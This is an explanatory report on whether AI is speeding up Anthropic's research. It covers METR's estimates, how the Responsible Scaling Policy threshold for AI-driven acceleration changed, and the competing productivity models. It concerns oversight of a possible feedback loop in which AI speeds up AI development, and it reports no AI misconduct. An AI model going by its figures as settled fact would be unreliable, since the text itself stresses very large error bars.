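METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which makes the jump harder to interpret. Larger models normally need more compute to train, so a sudden increase in compute would otherwise be the obvious cause. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the normal trend for training compute while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it. Part of the apparent jump would then come from comparing a model of normal size for its date with unusually small ones.

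dprkay eventually concluded that Anthropic's pace may have reached about twice the old rate only recently, after being closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. The charts can't distinguish this gradual increase from a jump and a single bend with much confidence. dprkay acknowledges that the error bars are very large and that the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. The causes are also uncertain. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment, two mentioned hiring as a major factor, and another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted except to say that it wasn't AI.

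### A safety threshold at a factor of two

The difference between 1.6 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. Under the version in force in April 2026, AI would reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically increased the pace of progress, for example by doubling it. Anthropic wanted the threshold to give warning at the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

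Anthropic reasoned that if the AECI slope showed no speedup in overall progress, AI could hardly be causing a large acceleration. This reasoning holds only if the other sources of progress stay the same. AI assistance could double research output while new ideas became harder to find, and the measured slope would then change little.

The policy changed in July 2026. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, the new threshold has two conditions:

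- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A rule that required AI by itself to double the pace of progress would take a larger overall acceleration to satisfy than one that required a doubling mainly due to AI. For example, METR estimates that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80% of that 90% increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

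The estimate also depends on the baseline, because comparing the recent pace with the fastest earlier period gives a lower ratio than comparing it with the earlier average. If the threshold applied to the industry frontier, one laboratory could cross it by overtaking another, without either speeding up.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

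No existing method can distinguish an AECI ratio of 1.97 from one of 2. METR's estimates of the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis, and just leaving out the Sonnet models and allowing for a jump lowered the ratio to 1.63. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

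Cotra, who was not involved in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic and Cotra also differ on how much AI must help researchers before overall progress doubles. In April, Anthropic estimated that this would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Cotra's estimate is about tenfold. In Cotra's simple model, research labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. To double the overall pace, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, and that requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then adds an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

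Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain from internal models by the time of METR's assessment. That gain is enough to explain a doubling under Cotra's model but far too small under Anthropic's April estimate, in which case something other than AI assistance would have to explain much of the acceleration.
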